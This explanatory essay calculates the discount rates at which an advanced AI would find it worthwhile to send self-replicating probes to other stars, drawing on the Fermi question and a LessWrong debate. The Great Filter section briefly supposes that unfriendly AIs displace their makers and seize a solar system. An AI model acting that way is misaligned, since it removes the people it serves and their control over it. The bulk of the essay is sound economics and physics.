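# Time discounting and interstellar expansion: how impatient must an AI be to stay home?

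## The question: costs now, returns after a journey between stars

Time discounting means giving a good less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and invest, mostly over spans shorter than a lifetime, but the same arithmetic applies to interstellar expansion. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that sent machines to other stars would use resources at once and then wait years, centuries or millions of years for anything in return, because nothing travels faster than light. If it discounts steeply enough, it has no reason to send them. The discount rate above which it would stay home can be calculated. That rate is relevant to what a very capable AI would do with the resources beyond its own solar system, and to the old puzzle of why astronomers see no sign that someone else's machines have spread through the Galaxy.

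Suppose an AI controls a solar system and has one spare unit of energy. It can spend the unit at home today on something it values, such as computation, or use it to send a probe to a nearby star. The probe builds solar collectors there and, fifty years after launch, has 100 units to spend on the same thing. To a perfectly patient AI, the probe is worth 100 times as much as spending the unit at home. If the AI discounts later goods at 3% a year, the 100 units are worth about 22 at the time of launch, so sending the probe is still better. At 10% a year they are worth about two-thirds of a unit, so it is better to spend the energy at home.

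The figure of 100 is only an illustration and is probably too low. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at a tenth of light speed has roughly 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun emits in far less than a billionth of a second. With a larger return, a more impatient AI could still find expansion worthwhile, but how much more impatient it could be depends on the delay.

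### Discount functions and discount rates

An agent's discount function, written D(t), is the weight it gives now to a good that arrives after a delay t. An agent that does not discount at all has D(t) = 1 for every delay. The simplest function that falls with time uses one constant rate:

D(t) = e^(−ρt)

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the pure discount rate, the yearly rate at which the agent values a good less only because it comes later. The formula compounds continuously, so a rate of 10% leaves 90.5% of the value after one year instead of 90%. For 100 units due at various dates, it gives these present values:

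| Pure discount rate | Due in 10 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 1,000 years | Time for the value to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0 | 90.5 | 36.8 | 693 years |
| 3% | 74.1 | 5.0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 23 years |
| 10% | 36.8 | 0.0045 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴² | 7 years |

The values that agents with discount rates of 3% and 10% place on the same return differ by a factor of two if it is ten years away, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ if it is a thousand years away. Small disagreements about ρ therefore matter a great deal over interstellar delays, and human behaviour does not provide a single value to use for an AI. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of experiments and field studies and found "spectacular variation" in the rates that different studies inferred.

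### Impatience, opportunity cost and hazard

Part of that variation comes from mixing up different reasons for wanting things early. Frederick and colleagues stress throughout their review that time preference itself needs to be separated from these other reasons. Two of them can make an AI deciding whether to send a probe act as if it were impatient.

One is opportunity cost, which is what the probe's resources would have yielded in their best alternative use. Take an AI with a pure discount rate of zero, whose industry at home grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. One unit invested at home becomes about 148 units after fifty years, against 100 from the probe. So the AI keeps the unit at home, even though it values year fifty as much as today. An outside observer could not tell it from an impatient AI until growth at home slows, as it eventually must inside one solar system. The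 patient AI then has a reason to launch. An AI with a high ρ does not, if its discounting alone makes the probe not worth launching.

The other is the hazard rate, the yearly chance that an investment or its owner is destroyed or dispossessed. If the distant collectors face a 1% hazard every year from launch onwards, they have about a 61% chance of lasting until year fifty, so the promised 100 units have an expected value of 61. A constant hazard h multiplies the expected value by e^(−ht), which has the same form as the discount function, and the two simply add:

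present value = payoff × e^(−(ρ + h)t)

An AI with no impatience and a 3% hazard thus values the future payoff the same as a perfectly safe AI with a 3% pure discount rate. Economists often combine the two into a single "discount rate". In *The Paradox of Doom*, for instance, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat the risk of human extinction as an indispensable component of this rate, whereas people can partly or fully hedge the risk of their own death by having children.

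Pure impatience and hazard are better treated separately here, because an AI can respond to a hazard by sending spare probes or guarding the ones it has. A hazard at home can also give an AI a reason to leave, which pure impatience never does, because a second base elsewhere is more valuable if the home system might be lost.

### Distances as delays

For a discounting agent, the distance to a star matters mainly because of the wait it imposes. The delays below are for one-way travel at constant speed, measured by clocks at home.

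| Journey | Distance in light-years | At light speed | At 10% of light speed | At 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 42 years | 420 years |
| To the edge of the local neighbourhood, some 10,000 star systems | 100 | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Across the disc of the Galaxy | 100,000 | 100,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years |
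| To the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 25 million years | 250 million years |

The payoff lag is the time from paying for a probe to getting its first return. It includes the flight, construction at the destination and, if the return must be sent home, the journey back. If the AI values computation wherever it happens, the return begins when the first collectors switch on. If it needs the results at home, a radio signal from Proxima Centauri adds 4.2 years, while cargo travelling at a tenth of light speed adds 42.

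A probe can take longer to copy itself than to reach another star. The engineer Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-copying probe in 1980. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) reports that it needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. If that probe flew to Proxima Centauri in 42 years and its first copy counted as the first return, the payoff lag would be 542 years. At a pure discount rate of 3%, the flight alone would reduce the return to 28% of its undiscounted value, and the 500 years of building would reduce it by another factor of about three million. For the nearest stars, an impatient AI would therefore gain more by shortening the building time than by shortening the flight.

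At galactic distances, no plausible factory can offset the discounting. Even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a good that arrives after 100,000 years has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the visible universe at about 5 × 10²². If the AI received all of them on that date, it would value them at less than a billionth of a billionth of one star today. The far side of the Galaxy therefore contributes next to nothing to the AI's decision, though it might still send a first probe, since the nearest star can yield returns within decades.

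### Self-replicating probes

The usual proposal for settling a galaxy is a self-replicating probe, a machine that builds industry and more probes from the material it finds at its destination. No one then has to build a separate ship at home for each star. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, and such machines are often named after him. In the version that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, the probe slows down near its target and lands on an asteroid, the most widely available landing place. It sets out solar collectors, extracts materials from the rock and builds equipment, which builds more equipment, until it can launch copies of itself. Freitas's replicator weighed 500 tons, on very conservative assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg argue, partly from the example of seeds and acorns, that 30 grams could be enough.

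The sender has to supply only the first generation of probes, because later generations draw on the material and energy of other stars. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that this first generation can be enough to reach the whole Galaxy. If every probe makes two successors, the thirty-eighth generation after the first probe has about 275 billion members, more than the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. The time needed depends on how long the probes take to fly and to build their successors. Earlier studies that the 2011 paper cites estimate that filling the Galaxy would take between 4 million and 300 million years.

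Replication raises the total return enormously, but most of the increase comes late. A patient AI counts nearly all of it, while an AI that discounts the future gives a return less weight the later it arrives, so it may care about the first few generations and hardly at all about the rest.

### The empty sky

Four million or 300 million years is a long time to wait for a return on an investment, but it is short compared with the Galaxy's age of around ten billion years. Other civilisations could have started long before us, so their probes, or things the probes built, ought to be here already. Why nobody sees them is known as the Fermi question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart strengthened the case by arguing that crossing the Galaxy could take as little as 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*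 (2026) recounts. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument and concluded that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist. Searches since then have not eased the problem. Ivliev cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case.

An answer to the question has to hold almost without exception, because a single launch can start a wave that keeps spreading on its own. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) models such waves across the whole universe with three inputs: how often a galaxy starts one, how fast it travels and how early the first can begin. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one galaxy in a million needs to have started one for half the universe to be full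 today. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. The model deliberately leaves out motives, so it can't be used to predict whether anyone would launch.

AI first entered this debate as a possible reason why we see no expanding civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming lasting, expanding life, and the astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that AI is that filter, with technical civilisations collapsing within 100 to 200 years. This would explain why we don't see the civilisations that built AI, but not why we don't see the AIs themselves. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that an unfriendly AI (UFAI) that displaced its makers and then expanded would itself be the expanding life that nobody observes. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises much the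 same objection to Garrett.

The objection assumes that such an expansion would be visible, but it might not be. A wave moving at nearly the speed of light arrives shortly after its first light, so few observers would see one coming. Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes that are dormant most of the time. But neither possibility explains why, in ten billion years, no wave has reached the Solar System and left something obvious behind.

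If AIs never set out for other stars, we have no expansion to observe. Perhaps many of them displace their makers, take over one solar system and stay there, because the returns from anything farther away would come too late to justify the resources spent on it. The idea is at least thirty years old. In *Re: Darwinian extropy*, Hanson (1996) was already answering a version of it by Dan Clemmensen on a mailing list. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) makes a related argument about biological beings. It guesses that intelligent extraterrestrials live a few millennia at most, and infers that they would want probes for neighbouring systems but not machines that copy themselves indefinitely. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov, whom Ivliev discusses at length, recently proposed a different reason for staying home. Popov's rational AI doesn't want a galactic empire, because the motives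 for one were only ever prestige and romance. An impatient AI, by contrast, might want everything the distant stars have to offer, and would take it if it could have it today.

The usual case for going also assumes a patient civilisation. Ivliev argues that almost any advanced civilisation should place backups at other stars if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that ruins the home system, V is the long-term value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny, a nonzero p and a finite V are supposed to be enough. But the inequality does not discount the loss, which may lie hundreds of millions of years away. Suppose the catastrophe comes once in a billion years on average. An AI with a pure discount rate of 0.1% then values protection against it at about a millionth of V, and at 3% at about one part in thirty million. Backups might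 still be worth building, but showing that would require actual numbers for c and V, because a small c is no longer enough.

There are two arguments that such impatience would not last. The first is that patient agents save more, claim more territory and eventually displace impatient ones. The second is that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove its own discounting.

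## The break-even discount rate for one voyage

Both arguments concern AIs that discount steeply enough to stay home. How steep that is depends on what a voyage costs, what it yields and how long the yield takes to arrive. The easiest case to calculate has a single payment at the end. An AI spends c on a probe today and receives B after a payoff lag of T years. At launch the payment is worth B × e^(−ρT), and the AI launches if that is more than c. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by T gives the rule:

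launch if ρ < ln(B/c) / T

The right-hand side is the break-even discount rate. In the earlier example, where one unit of energy yielded 100 units fifty years later, it is ln(100)/50, or 9.2% a year, so the AI with a rate of 3% launched and the one with a rate of 10% did not.

The break-even rate is proportional to the logarithm of the return and inversely proportional to the lag. Raising the return from 100 units to 10,000 doubles the rate, and so does cutting the lag from fifty years to twenty-five.

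*Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* (Ceyssens, Driesen and colleagues, 2011) applies this rule to a human investor who borrows at only 1% a year and waits 1,000 years. The project would have to return 20,959 times the original investment to break even, and the paper concludes that commercial funding is unlikely. No ordinary business returns that much, but a star might, because a star like the Sun emits in one year about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the energy needed to launch a small probe at nearly the speed of light.

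### From one payment to a yearly flow

A star does not hand over its energy on the day the probe arrives. It shines for billions of years, and an impatient AI gives the later years almost no weight. Let F be the energy the AI gets from the star each year, starting T years after launch. If the flow started today and never stopped, its present value would be F/ρ. An AI with a discount rate of 3% thus values an endless flow at about 33 years' worth of it. Starting T years later multiplies the value by e^(−ρT), and at break-even the result equals the cost:

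(F/ρ) × e^(−ρT) = c

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ρT + ln ρ = ln(F/c)

with ρ as a yearly rate and T in years. The formula treats the star as everlasting, which is harmless as long as it shines for much longer than 1/ρ years. At a discount rate of 0.0032%, the lowest that comes up below, 1/ρ is about 31,000 years.

The equation has an exact solution, ρ = W(FT/c)/T, where W is the Lambert function (W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x). Successive guesses work just as well. With ln(F/c) = 35.3 and a lag of 100 years, ignoring the ln ρ term gives a first guess of 35.3%. The logarithm of 0.353 is −1.04, so the next guess is (35.3 + 1.04)/100, or 36.3%, and further rounds hardly change it.

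The single-payment rule overstates the break-even rate for a star if B is the star's lifetime energy output. Five billion years of sunlight come to about 6 × 10⁴³ joules (J). Counting all of it as arriving on the day the collectors switch on gives a break-even rate of 58% for a 100-year lag, instead of 36%. The extra 22 percentage points come from energy that the AI would have to wait millions or billions of years to collect.

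F should also include only the energy that the AI uses, which may be less than the star emits. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) expects a self-replicating probe to favour exploration over filling up each system, since a system holds far more material than the probe needs to copy itself. A probe that makes a few copies and moves on leaves nearly all of the starlight unused. The calculations here assume that the probe stays and builds collectors around the star.

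### What a launch costs

Armstrong and Sandberg treat energy as the main requirement for a launch, assuming that automated industry can supply the machinery. They consider several probes that each deliver a 30-gram replicator and differ mostly in how they brake. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel from the start, which adds to its launch mass. The launch mass is 35 tonnes with a fission rocket at half the speed of light, 15 tonnes with a fusion rocket at 80%, and only 5 kg with an antimatter rocket at 99%. The lightest probe weighs 1 kg and has no braking rocket. It is meant for galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would do much of the braking.

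The "six hours" in the title of their paper is how long the Sun would take to power the launches in the fusion version, which sends two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at 80% of light speed. The Sun could power all 1.5 billion launches in that time even if the collectors turned only a third of its light into usable energy and the launchers wasted half of that. The version without rockets would need only 24 minutes to launch 165 billion probes towards 4.1 billion galaxies.

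Ivliev considers a slower voyage that needs less energy. A 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ J, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. At the high end, a probe might need tens of tonnes of shielding against dust or have to carry something as heavy as Freitas's 500-ton replicator. The table compares the energy needed in these cases. Its last column applies the flow formula to a star like the Sun, which emits 1.2 × 10³⁴ J a year, with a payoff lag of 100 years in every case.

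| Probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch energy | Time the Sun takes to emit it | Break-even discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, braking not included | 1% | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 0.1 trillionths of a second | 48% |
| 1 kg, no braking rocket | 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 1.4 billionths of a second | 39% |
| 5 kg, antimatter rocket | 99% | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ J | 8 billionths of a second | 37% |
| 35 tonnes, fission rocket | 50% | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 1.3 millionths of a second | 32% |
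| 15 tonnes, fusion rocket | 80% | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 2.4 millionths of a second | 31% |
| 50 tonnes, mostly shielding | 90% | 5.8 × 10²¹ J | 15 millionths of a second | 30% |
| 500-ton replicator with a fusion rocket | 80% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ J | 39 seconds | 15% |

The most expensive probe costs more than 300 trillion times as much as the cheapest, yet its break-even rate is still about a third as high. (For the 1 kg probe, Armstrong and Sandberg print a kinetic energy ten times higher than the one here. Their own total fits the lower figure.)

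*Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls energy the primary obstacle to interstellar travel and suggests using pulsars, the fast-spinning remnants of dead stars, to accelerate probes. This could help someone with little energy, but it would be a bad choice for an impatient AI that already runs a solar system. The nearest known pulsars are hundreds of light-years away, and the centuries spent reaching one would lower the break-even rate far more than saving the launch energy could raise it.

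### How the rate falls with the lag

The next table varies the lag and fixes the energy spent, c, at 5.5 × 10¹⁸ J, the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe at 99% of light speed, so F/c is 2.2 × 10¹⁵. The third column gives the rates for a voyage that uses a million times more energy. The last column shows the inflated rates that result from treating five billion years of starlight as if it all arrived at once.

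| Payoff lag | Break-even discount rate | At a million times the cost | With lifetime output as one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 341% | 208% | 577% |
| 100 years | 36% | 23% | 58% |
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 years | 0.41% | 0.27% | 0.58% |
| 100,000 years | 0.043% | 0.030% | 0.058% |
| 1 million years | 0.0045% | 0.0032% | 0.0058% |

With continuous compounding, a discount rate can exceed 100%. At 341% a year, a good loses half its value for every 74 days of delay, and one due in a year has about 3% of the weight of the same good today. An AI would have to be more impatient than that to turn down a star that starts producing returns in ten years.

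Each tenfold increase in the lag cuts the break-even rate by a factor of about nine, but making the voyage a million times more expensive cuts it by only 30% to 40%. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the higher cost subtracts 13.8 from the right-hand side of the flow equation and lowers the break-even rate ρ by slightly less than 13.8/T. The drop is about 13 percentage points at a lag of 100 years and a little over one at 1,000 years.

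Other errors in the inputs affect the rate in the same way. If the collectors capture only a third of the starlight, the rate falls by at most 1.1/T. Proxima Centauri is a red dwarf some 600 times fainter than the Sun, which lowers the rate by up to 6.4/T and leaves it at about 30% a year for a lag of 100 years. If 999 probes in 1,000 fail, the rate falls by 6.9/T. Ceyssens and colleagues assume a cost of one trillion dollars for a basic interstellar probe. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 7 × 10¹⁹ J, only 13 times the energy in the table. Even a voyage that used all the energy the Sun emits in a day would break even at 8.4% a year if the star began to yield energy after a century.

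Solving the same formula for the lag gives the longest wait that a given AI would accept, (ln(F/c) − ln ρ)/ρ. At the costs in the table, an AI with a discount rate of 10% would wait up to 376 years for a star, one with a rate of 3% about 1,300 years, and one with a rate of 0.1% about 42,000 years.

### Building time

The lag in these formulas lasts until the star's output is available, so it includes the time a probe spends building solar collectors after it lands on an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how long the building would take in our own solar system if the material came from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use the power to mine rock, turn it into collectors and launch these into orbit around the Sun, and the collectors beam back power for more mining. Each cycle takes five years. The power grows exponentially,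 and after 31 years Mercury is gone, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Because the AI receives very little power until near the end, treating the whole flow as starting in year 31 is a reasonable approximation, though a 30-gram replicator would need some extra time to make the first square kilometre of panels.

Faster growth would shorten this stage. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery describes a factory on the Moon where each machine builds two more every six months, producing about a million machines within six years. An ordinary project has a fixed capacity and earns a fixed income, so discounting makes each later year's income worth less. Ellery argues that the capacity of self-replicating machines grows faster than the discount factor shrinks.

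With those numbers the population grows at a continuous rate of about 220% a year, which outpaces any lower discount rate. But nothing multiplies during the flight, and growth around a single star ends when the collectors intercept all the light. Replication can therefore cut decades from the lag at the destination, but the AI still has to discount for the travel time.

### Fast probes and slow ones

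A faster probe arrives sooner but needs more energy, and the energy rises steeply near the speed of light. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the kinetic energy as (γ − 1) × mass × (speed of light)², where the Lorentz factor γ is 1.15 at half the speed of light, 1.67 at 80% and 7.1 at 99%. Braking is an even bigger problem, because the fuel needed to stop the probe grows exponentially with speed. To deliver a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket, a probe needs a mass of 20 kg if it is launched at half the speed of light and more than a billion tonnes if it is launched at 99%.

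The table below uses these masses from Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation and adds 31 years of building to each flight time. Both destinations are stars as bright as the Sun.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Launch energy | Break-even rate, star 4.2 light-years away | Break-even rate, star 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 g | 1.5 × 10¹¹ J | 12% | 0.58% |
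| 10% | 0.1 kg | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 65% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 20 kg | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ J | 97% | 17% |
| 80% | 13,600 kg | 8.1 × 10²⁰ J | 84% | 20% |
| 99% | 1.3 × 10¹² kg | 7.0 × 10²⁹ J | 31% | 9.2% |

For the nearer star, half the speed of light is the best of these choices. Most of the lag is building time, so going faster would save at most four years out of nearly forty, which does not justify the extra fuel. At 100 light-years, the flight takes up most of the lag, and 80% of the speed of light is slightly better. Therefore, even the most impatient AI that would still make the voyage should not fly as fast as it can, unless it has a better brake than a fusion rocket. A magnetic sail, which slows down by pushing against charged particles or magnetic fields, would need far less fuel.

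A patient AI would save little energy by flying slowly. At a discount rate of 3%, going to the nearer star at half the speed of light instead of a tenth brings the payoff forward by about 34 years and makes it worth 2.7 times as much at launch. The gain is equivalent to several years of the Sun's output, while the extra energy for the faster probe is less than the Sun emits in a billionth of a second. Slow probes make sense mainly when something other than energy limits the speed.

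The launcher is one such limit. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) considers probes with laser-driven sails. For a given laser and sail material, the speed scales as mass^(−1/4), so a probe that is 10,000 times heavier travels ten times more slowly. A laser that could send one gram to Proxima in 21 years would need 210 years to send a ten-kilogram replicator. An impatient AI would do better to build a bigger laser or make the replicator lighter.

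Dust is another limit. Sandberg estimates how many probes it takes for at least one to get through, and once the grains are dangerous, the number rises exponentially with distance. The break-even rate depends on the logarithm of cost, so exponential growth in cost lowers it more than slower growth would. If an AI had to double the number of probes for every ten light-years of flight at half the speed of light, its costs would double for every twenty years of travel. Like a hazard rate, that would take up to 3.5 percentage points off the break-even rate at any distance.

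An AI might also wait for a better launcher. By Sandberg's rule, a later probe arrives first if the delay is shorter than L/v₁ − L/v₂, where L is the distance, v₁ the speed available now and v₂ the speed available later. For a star 4.2 light-years away, an AI that could double its speed from 10% to 20% of light speed would get there sooner by waiting, provided it waited less than 21 years. So an AI that stays home for two decades may be doing so because it is impatient to arrive. This explains a short delay, but not one of millions of years, because no improvement can take a probe past the speed of light.

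### Value at the new star and value sent home

So far the AI has valued a joule used at the new star as much as a joule used at home. An AI that cares only about its own solar system has to bring the benefit back, and information is the easiest thing to bring. Some information takes a lot of energy to produce but little to send. A search through a vast number of possible machines might take a large share of a star's output, yet the best design would fit into a short radio message. The same is true of a mathematical proof or the result of a long experiment. The message is worth the energy the AI would otherwise have used at home to get the same result.

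Suppose that the new star saves the AI 1% of the Sun's output in this way. For a probe that travels to a star 4.2 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, the lag is 77 years: 42 of flight, 31 of building and about four for the signal. If the voyage takes 5.5 × 10¹⁸ J, as assumed above, the break-even rate is 41%, compared with 47% if the AI could benefit from the star's whole output. Such an AI could be much more impatient than a human investor and still find the voyage worthwhile.

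Energy or raw material is harder to deliver. If only a thousandth of the star's output reached home as usable energy, but arrived at the speed of light, the break-even rate would be 38%. If it came as cargo at a tenth of the speed of light, the return trip would take another 42 years and the rate would drop to 26%. Losing 99.9% of the energy on the way lowers the break-even rate less than waiting for a slow ship does.

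Ceyssens and colleagues are much gloomier because they expect almost nothing to come back. Every realistic mission they know of is one-way, and only signals could return until settlers had built a second civilisation, which could take centuries. They do not see what anyone would trade. They also deliberately assume modest growth, with the economy levelling off at perhaps two to five times its present size. They exclude continued exponential growth and a technological singularity because either would make a starship trivial to pay for. An AI in command of a solar system's industry is very close to the case they excluded. Their objection that little would come back does apply to an AI that would have no use for a distant star's research, however cheap the starship.

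All of these returns also depend on the machines at the destination still working for the AI that sent them, which is a separate risk.

### Why slow probes are a closer call

At a tenth of the speed of light, a voyage to the nearest stars would be worthwhile even if the discount rate equalled the returns that human investors expect, which Ellery puts at an average of 10% a year over the past half century. At 1% of light speed the answer is less clear, because the lag for a star 4.2 light-years away, including the signal home, rises from 77 years to about 455. The table shows the break-even rates for two assumed yearly returns, again for a voyage that requires 5.5 × 10¹⁸ J. The lower is 5.5 × 10²⁴ J, the sunlight that a planet like the Earth intercepts in a year.

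| Yearly return | At 10% of light speed | At 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output of a Sun-like star | 47% | 8.3% |
| Sunlight intercepted by an Earth-sized planet | 20% | 3.8% |

At a discount rate of 10%, only the faster probe is worth launching, and this holds on either assumption. At 5%, the slower probe is worth launching only if its builder can use something like the whole star.

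Small changes in the discount rate also make an enormous difference over so long a wait. At 7% a year, the whole star is worth over 400 times the energy used for the slow probe, but at 10% it is worth less than a thousandth of that energy. An AI that is unsure of its future hazards or of the building time could easily misjudge the effective rate by three percentage points, so the energy calculation alone is a weak reason to expect it to launch a slow probe. Shortening the wait would help more than reducing the energy used, and an AI with a star's energy available could most obviously do that by flying faster.

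### If extra energy is worth little

An AI that already has a star might not value a second one nearly as much. This matters less than one might expect, because the launch energy comes from the same abundant supply and is also worth little to the AI.

Suppose the AI's satisfaction rises by the same amount every time its energy supply doubles. Economists often make this assumption, called logarithmic value, about people and money. A second Sun-like star then adds ln 2, or 0.69, units of value a year. Taking the launch energy c out of a yearly supply E reduces value by c/E units. Since E here equals F, the only change to the flow equation is that 0.69 × F replaces F. This lowers the break-even rate by less than 0.4/T, or less than 0.4 percentage points at a lag of 100 years.

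The calculation changes if value has a ceiling, as it would for an AI that wants to carry out one task as reliably as possible and gets closer to certainty with each addition of energy. This value can be written as 1 − e^(−E/k), where k is the yearly energy that brings the AI 63% of the way to the ceiling. If k is much smaller than E, the second star closes nearly all of the remaining gap, e^(−E/k), while the launch widens the gap by a fraction c/k for one year. The AI should then compare k, rather than F, with c. If k is a billionth of the Sun's yearly output, the break-even rate at a lag of 100 years is still 16%.

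That number is misleading, however, because with E a billion times larger than k, the second star would close a gap of only e^(−1,000,000,000), which almost any other consideration would outweigh. A slight worry that the probe might one day become a rival would keep the AI at home. The number is also misleading for an AI that wants only to know what other planetary systems are like. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* argues that a successful visit matters less the farther away the system is, and surveying a thousandth red dwarf may add little to what the AI learned from the first 999. Such AIs could have a pure discount rate of zero and still never launch, or launch a few probes and stop.

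## Whether expansion stops at some distance

An AI with a pure discount rate of 3% would wait at most about 1,300 years for a star. This seems to limit its expansion to stars within 1,300 light-years, since it couldn't reach a more distant one in time. PhilGoetz (2011) went further in the LessWrong forum post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, arguing that an AI with an ordinary discount rate has no reason to leave its planet.

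The argument compares how fast territory grows with how fast its value shrinks. Nothing travels faster than light, so t years after the first launch an AI can hold at most the stars within t light-years, a region whose volume grows as t³. The weight the AI gives to a good produced in year t falls as e^(−ρt), where ρ is its discount rate. At a rate of 5%, the territory grows eightfold between year 100 and year 200, while the weight of each star's output falls by a factor of 148. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 the territory again grows eightfold, but the weight falls by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. The product t³ × e^(−ρt) peaks at t = 3/ρ, which is year 60 for this AI, and years far beyond the peak add almost nothing.

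PhilGoetz's post treats the Galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars and starts the expansion at its dense centre, so the AI holds about 120t² stars after t years. The post discounts value at about 7% a year, which halves it with each ten years of delay. It finds that everything after the first ten years contributes only 3.3% of the total, and concludes that "we need not even consider expansion beyond our planet".

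The 3.3% is the share of value that arrives in the first ten years, not the share that arrives after them. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly evaluated the same integral with several programs and got about 24,000 units of value for the first ten years and 721,000 for all time, so 97% comes after year ten. The post still has the original figures. The value does eventually fall to almost nothing, but later than PhilGoetz thought, with half of it arriving within 39 years and 99% within 121.

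Even with the original figures, the conclusion does not follow, because the post includes no comparison between expanding and staying home. In its units, a single star kept forever is worth 1/ρ, or about 14. The post's total of 6,006 is over 400 times that value, and the corrected total is 50,000 times that value. Another commenter, CuSithBell, asked whether an AI with the same values that expanded anyway would be better off. PhilGoetz replied that expanding means giving up something else. The post gives no estimate of how much, and a probe takes a tiny fraction of a star's output.

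### What the nearby stars are worth

At 7% a year, nearly all the value lies within about 120 light-years. The Galaxy's disc is roughly a thousand light-years thick, so on this scale an expanding sphere is a better model than a flat disc. Near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, which puts 0.017t³ stars within t light-years. Suppose that the AI values every star equally, that its probes travel at light speed, that it can use a star as soon as a probe arrives, and that the density is the same everywhere. In units of one star's yearly output, the other stars are then worth

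∫ 0.017 t³ × e^(−ρt) dt = 0.1/ρ⁴

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The home star is worth 1/ρ, so the others are together worth 0.1/ρ³ times as much.

| Pure discount rate | Value of all other stars, as a multiple of the home star | Half the value lies within | 99% of the value lies within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1 | 6 light-years | 18 light-years |
| 10% | 100 | 27 light-years | 84 light-years |
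| 5% | 800 | 53 light-years | 168 light-years |
| 3% | 3,700 | 89 light-years | 280 light-years |
| 1% | 100,000 | 267 light-years | 841 light-years |

An AI with a rate of 5% would therefore care almost nothing about stars more than 170 light-years away, and would still gain 800 times the value of its home star by expanding. At 46% the other stars are worth only as much as the home star, but that is still far more than the probes cost. (The estimate is rough at that rate, because half the value would have to come from the four stars within six light-years.)

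The assumptions favour expansion. Most of the Sun's neighbours are red dwarfs, and if the average star were worth a tenth of the home star, all the other stars together would be worth 80 times the home star at a rate of 5%, instead of 800 times. If instead the AI needed 31 years to build collectors at each star, the multiple would be 170. Speed matters more, because the multiple depends on its cube. At a tenth of light speed and a rate of 5%, the other stars together are worth only 0.8 times the home star. PhilGoetz mentions an AI that burns up each star on arrival, and expects such an AI to care much less about the future. Burning up the stars would bring the returns forward, but the AI could burn up its home star at once too, so the multiple would not change.

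Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same mathematics to ask whether people today should prioritize the far future. The exponential term there works like a hazard rate, giving the chance that some later event cancels the effect of a present choice. If settlers travel at a tenth of light speed, Tarsney finds that a rate of 1% outweighs the growth after about 3,200 years at the latest, and a rate of 0.1% after 43,000.

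In that model, the home planet provides most of the value at discount rates above roughly 0.3%. But Tarsney values that planet at twenty settled stars and spreads the Galaxy's stars evenly through a sphere 130,000 light-years in radius, making them about 180 times sparser than they are near the Sun. With the local density, the stars would provide most of the value at any rate below about 1.7%. The Galaxy-wide average is a poor guide for an impatient AI because most of its return comes from nearby stars.

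### Objections to the discount rate

*Rationalists don't care about the future* uses a discount rate of 7%, which PhilGoetz took from average returns on investment. Steve_Rayhawk objected in a comment that even a perfectly patient investor would demand the market return, so the 7% may measure only opportunity cost, which would fall once the economy stopped growing exponentially. The speed-of-light limit that the post relies on rules out endless exponential growth, so it undermines the post's choice of rate.

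The commenter Manfred accepted the mathematics and took it as a reason to reject exponential discounting, since people do care what happens fifty years from now. PhilGoetz defended exponential discounting as the only consistent kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a rational agent may care about whatever it likes. We can use the argument to work out what follows from a given discount rate, but not to predict which rate an AI will have.

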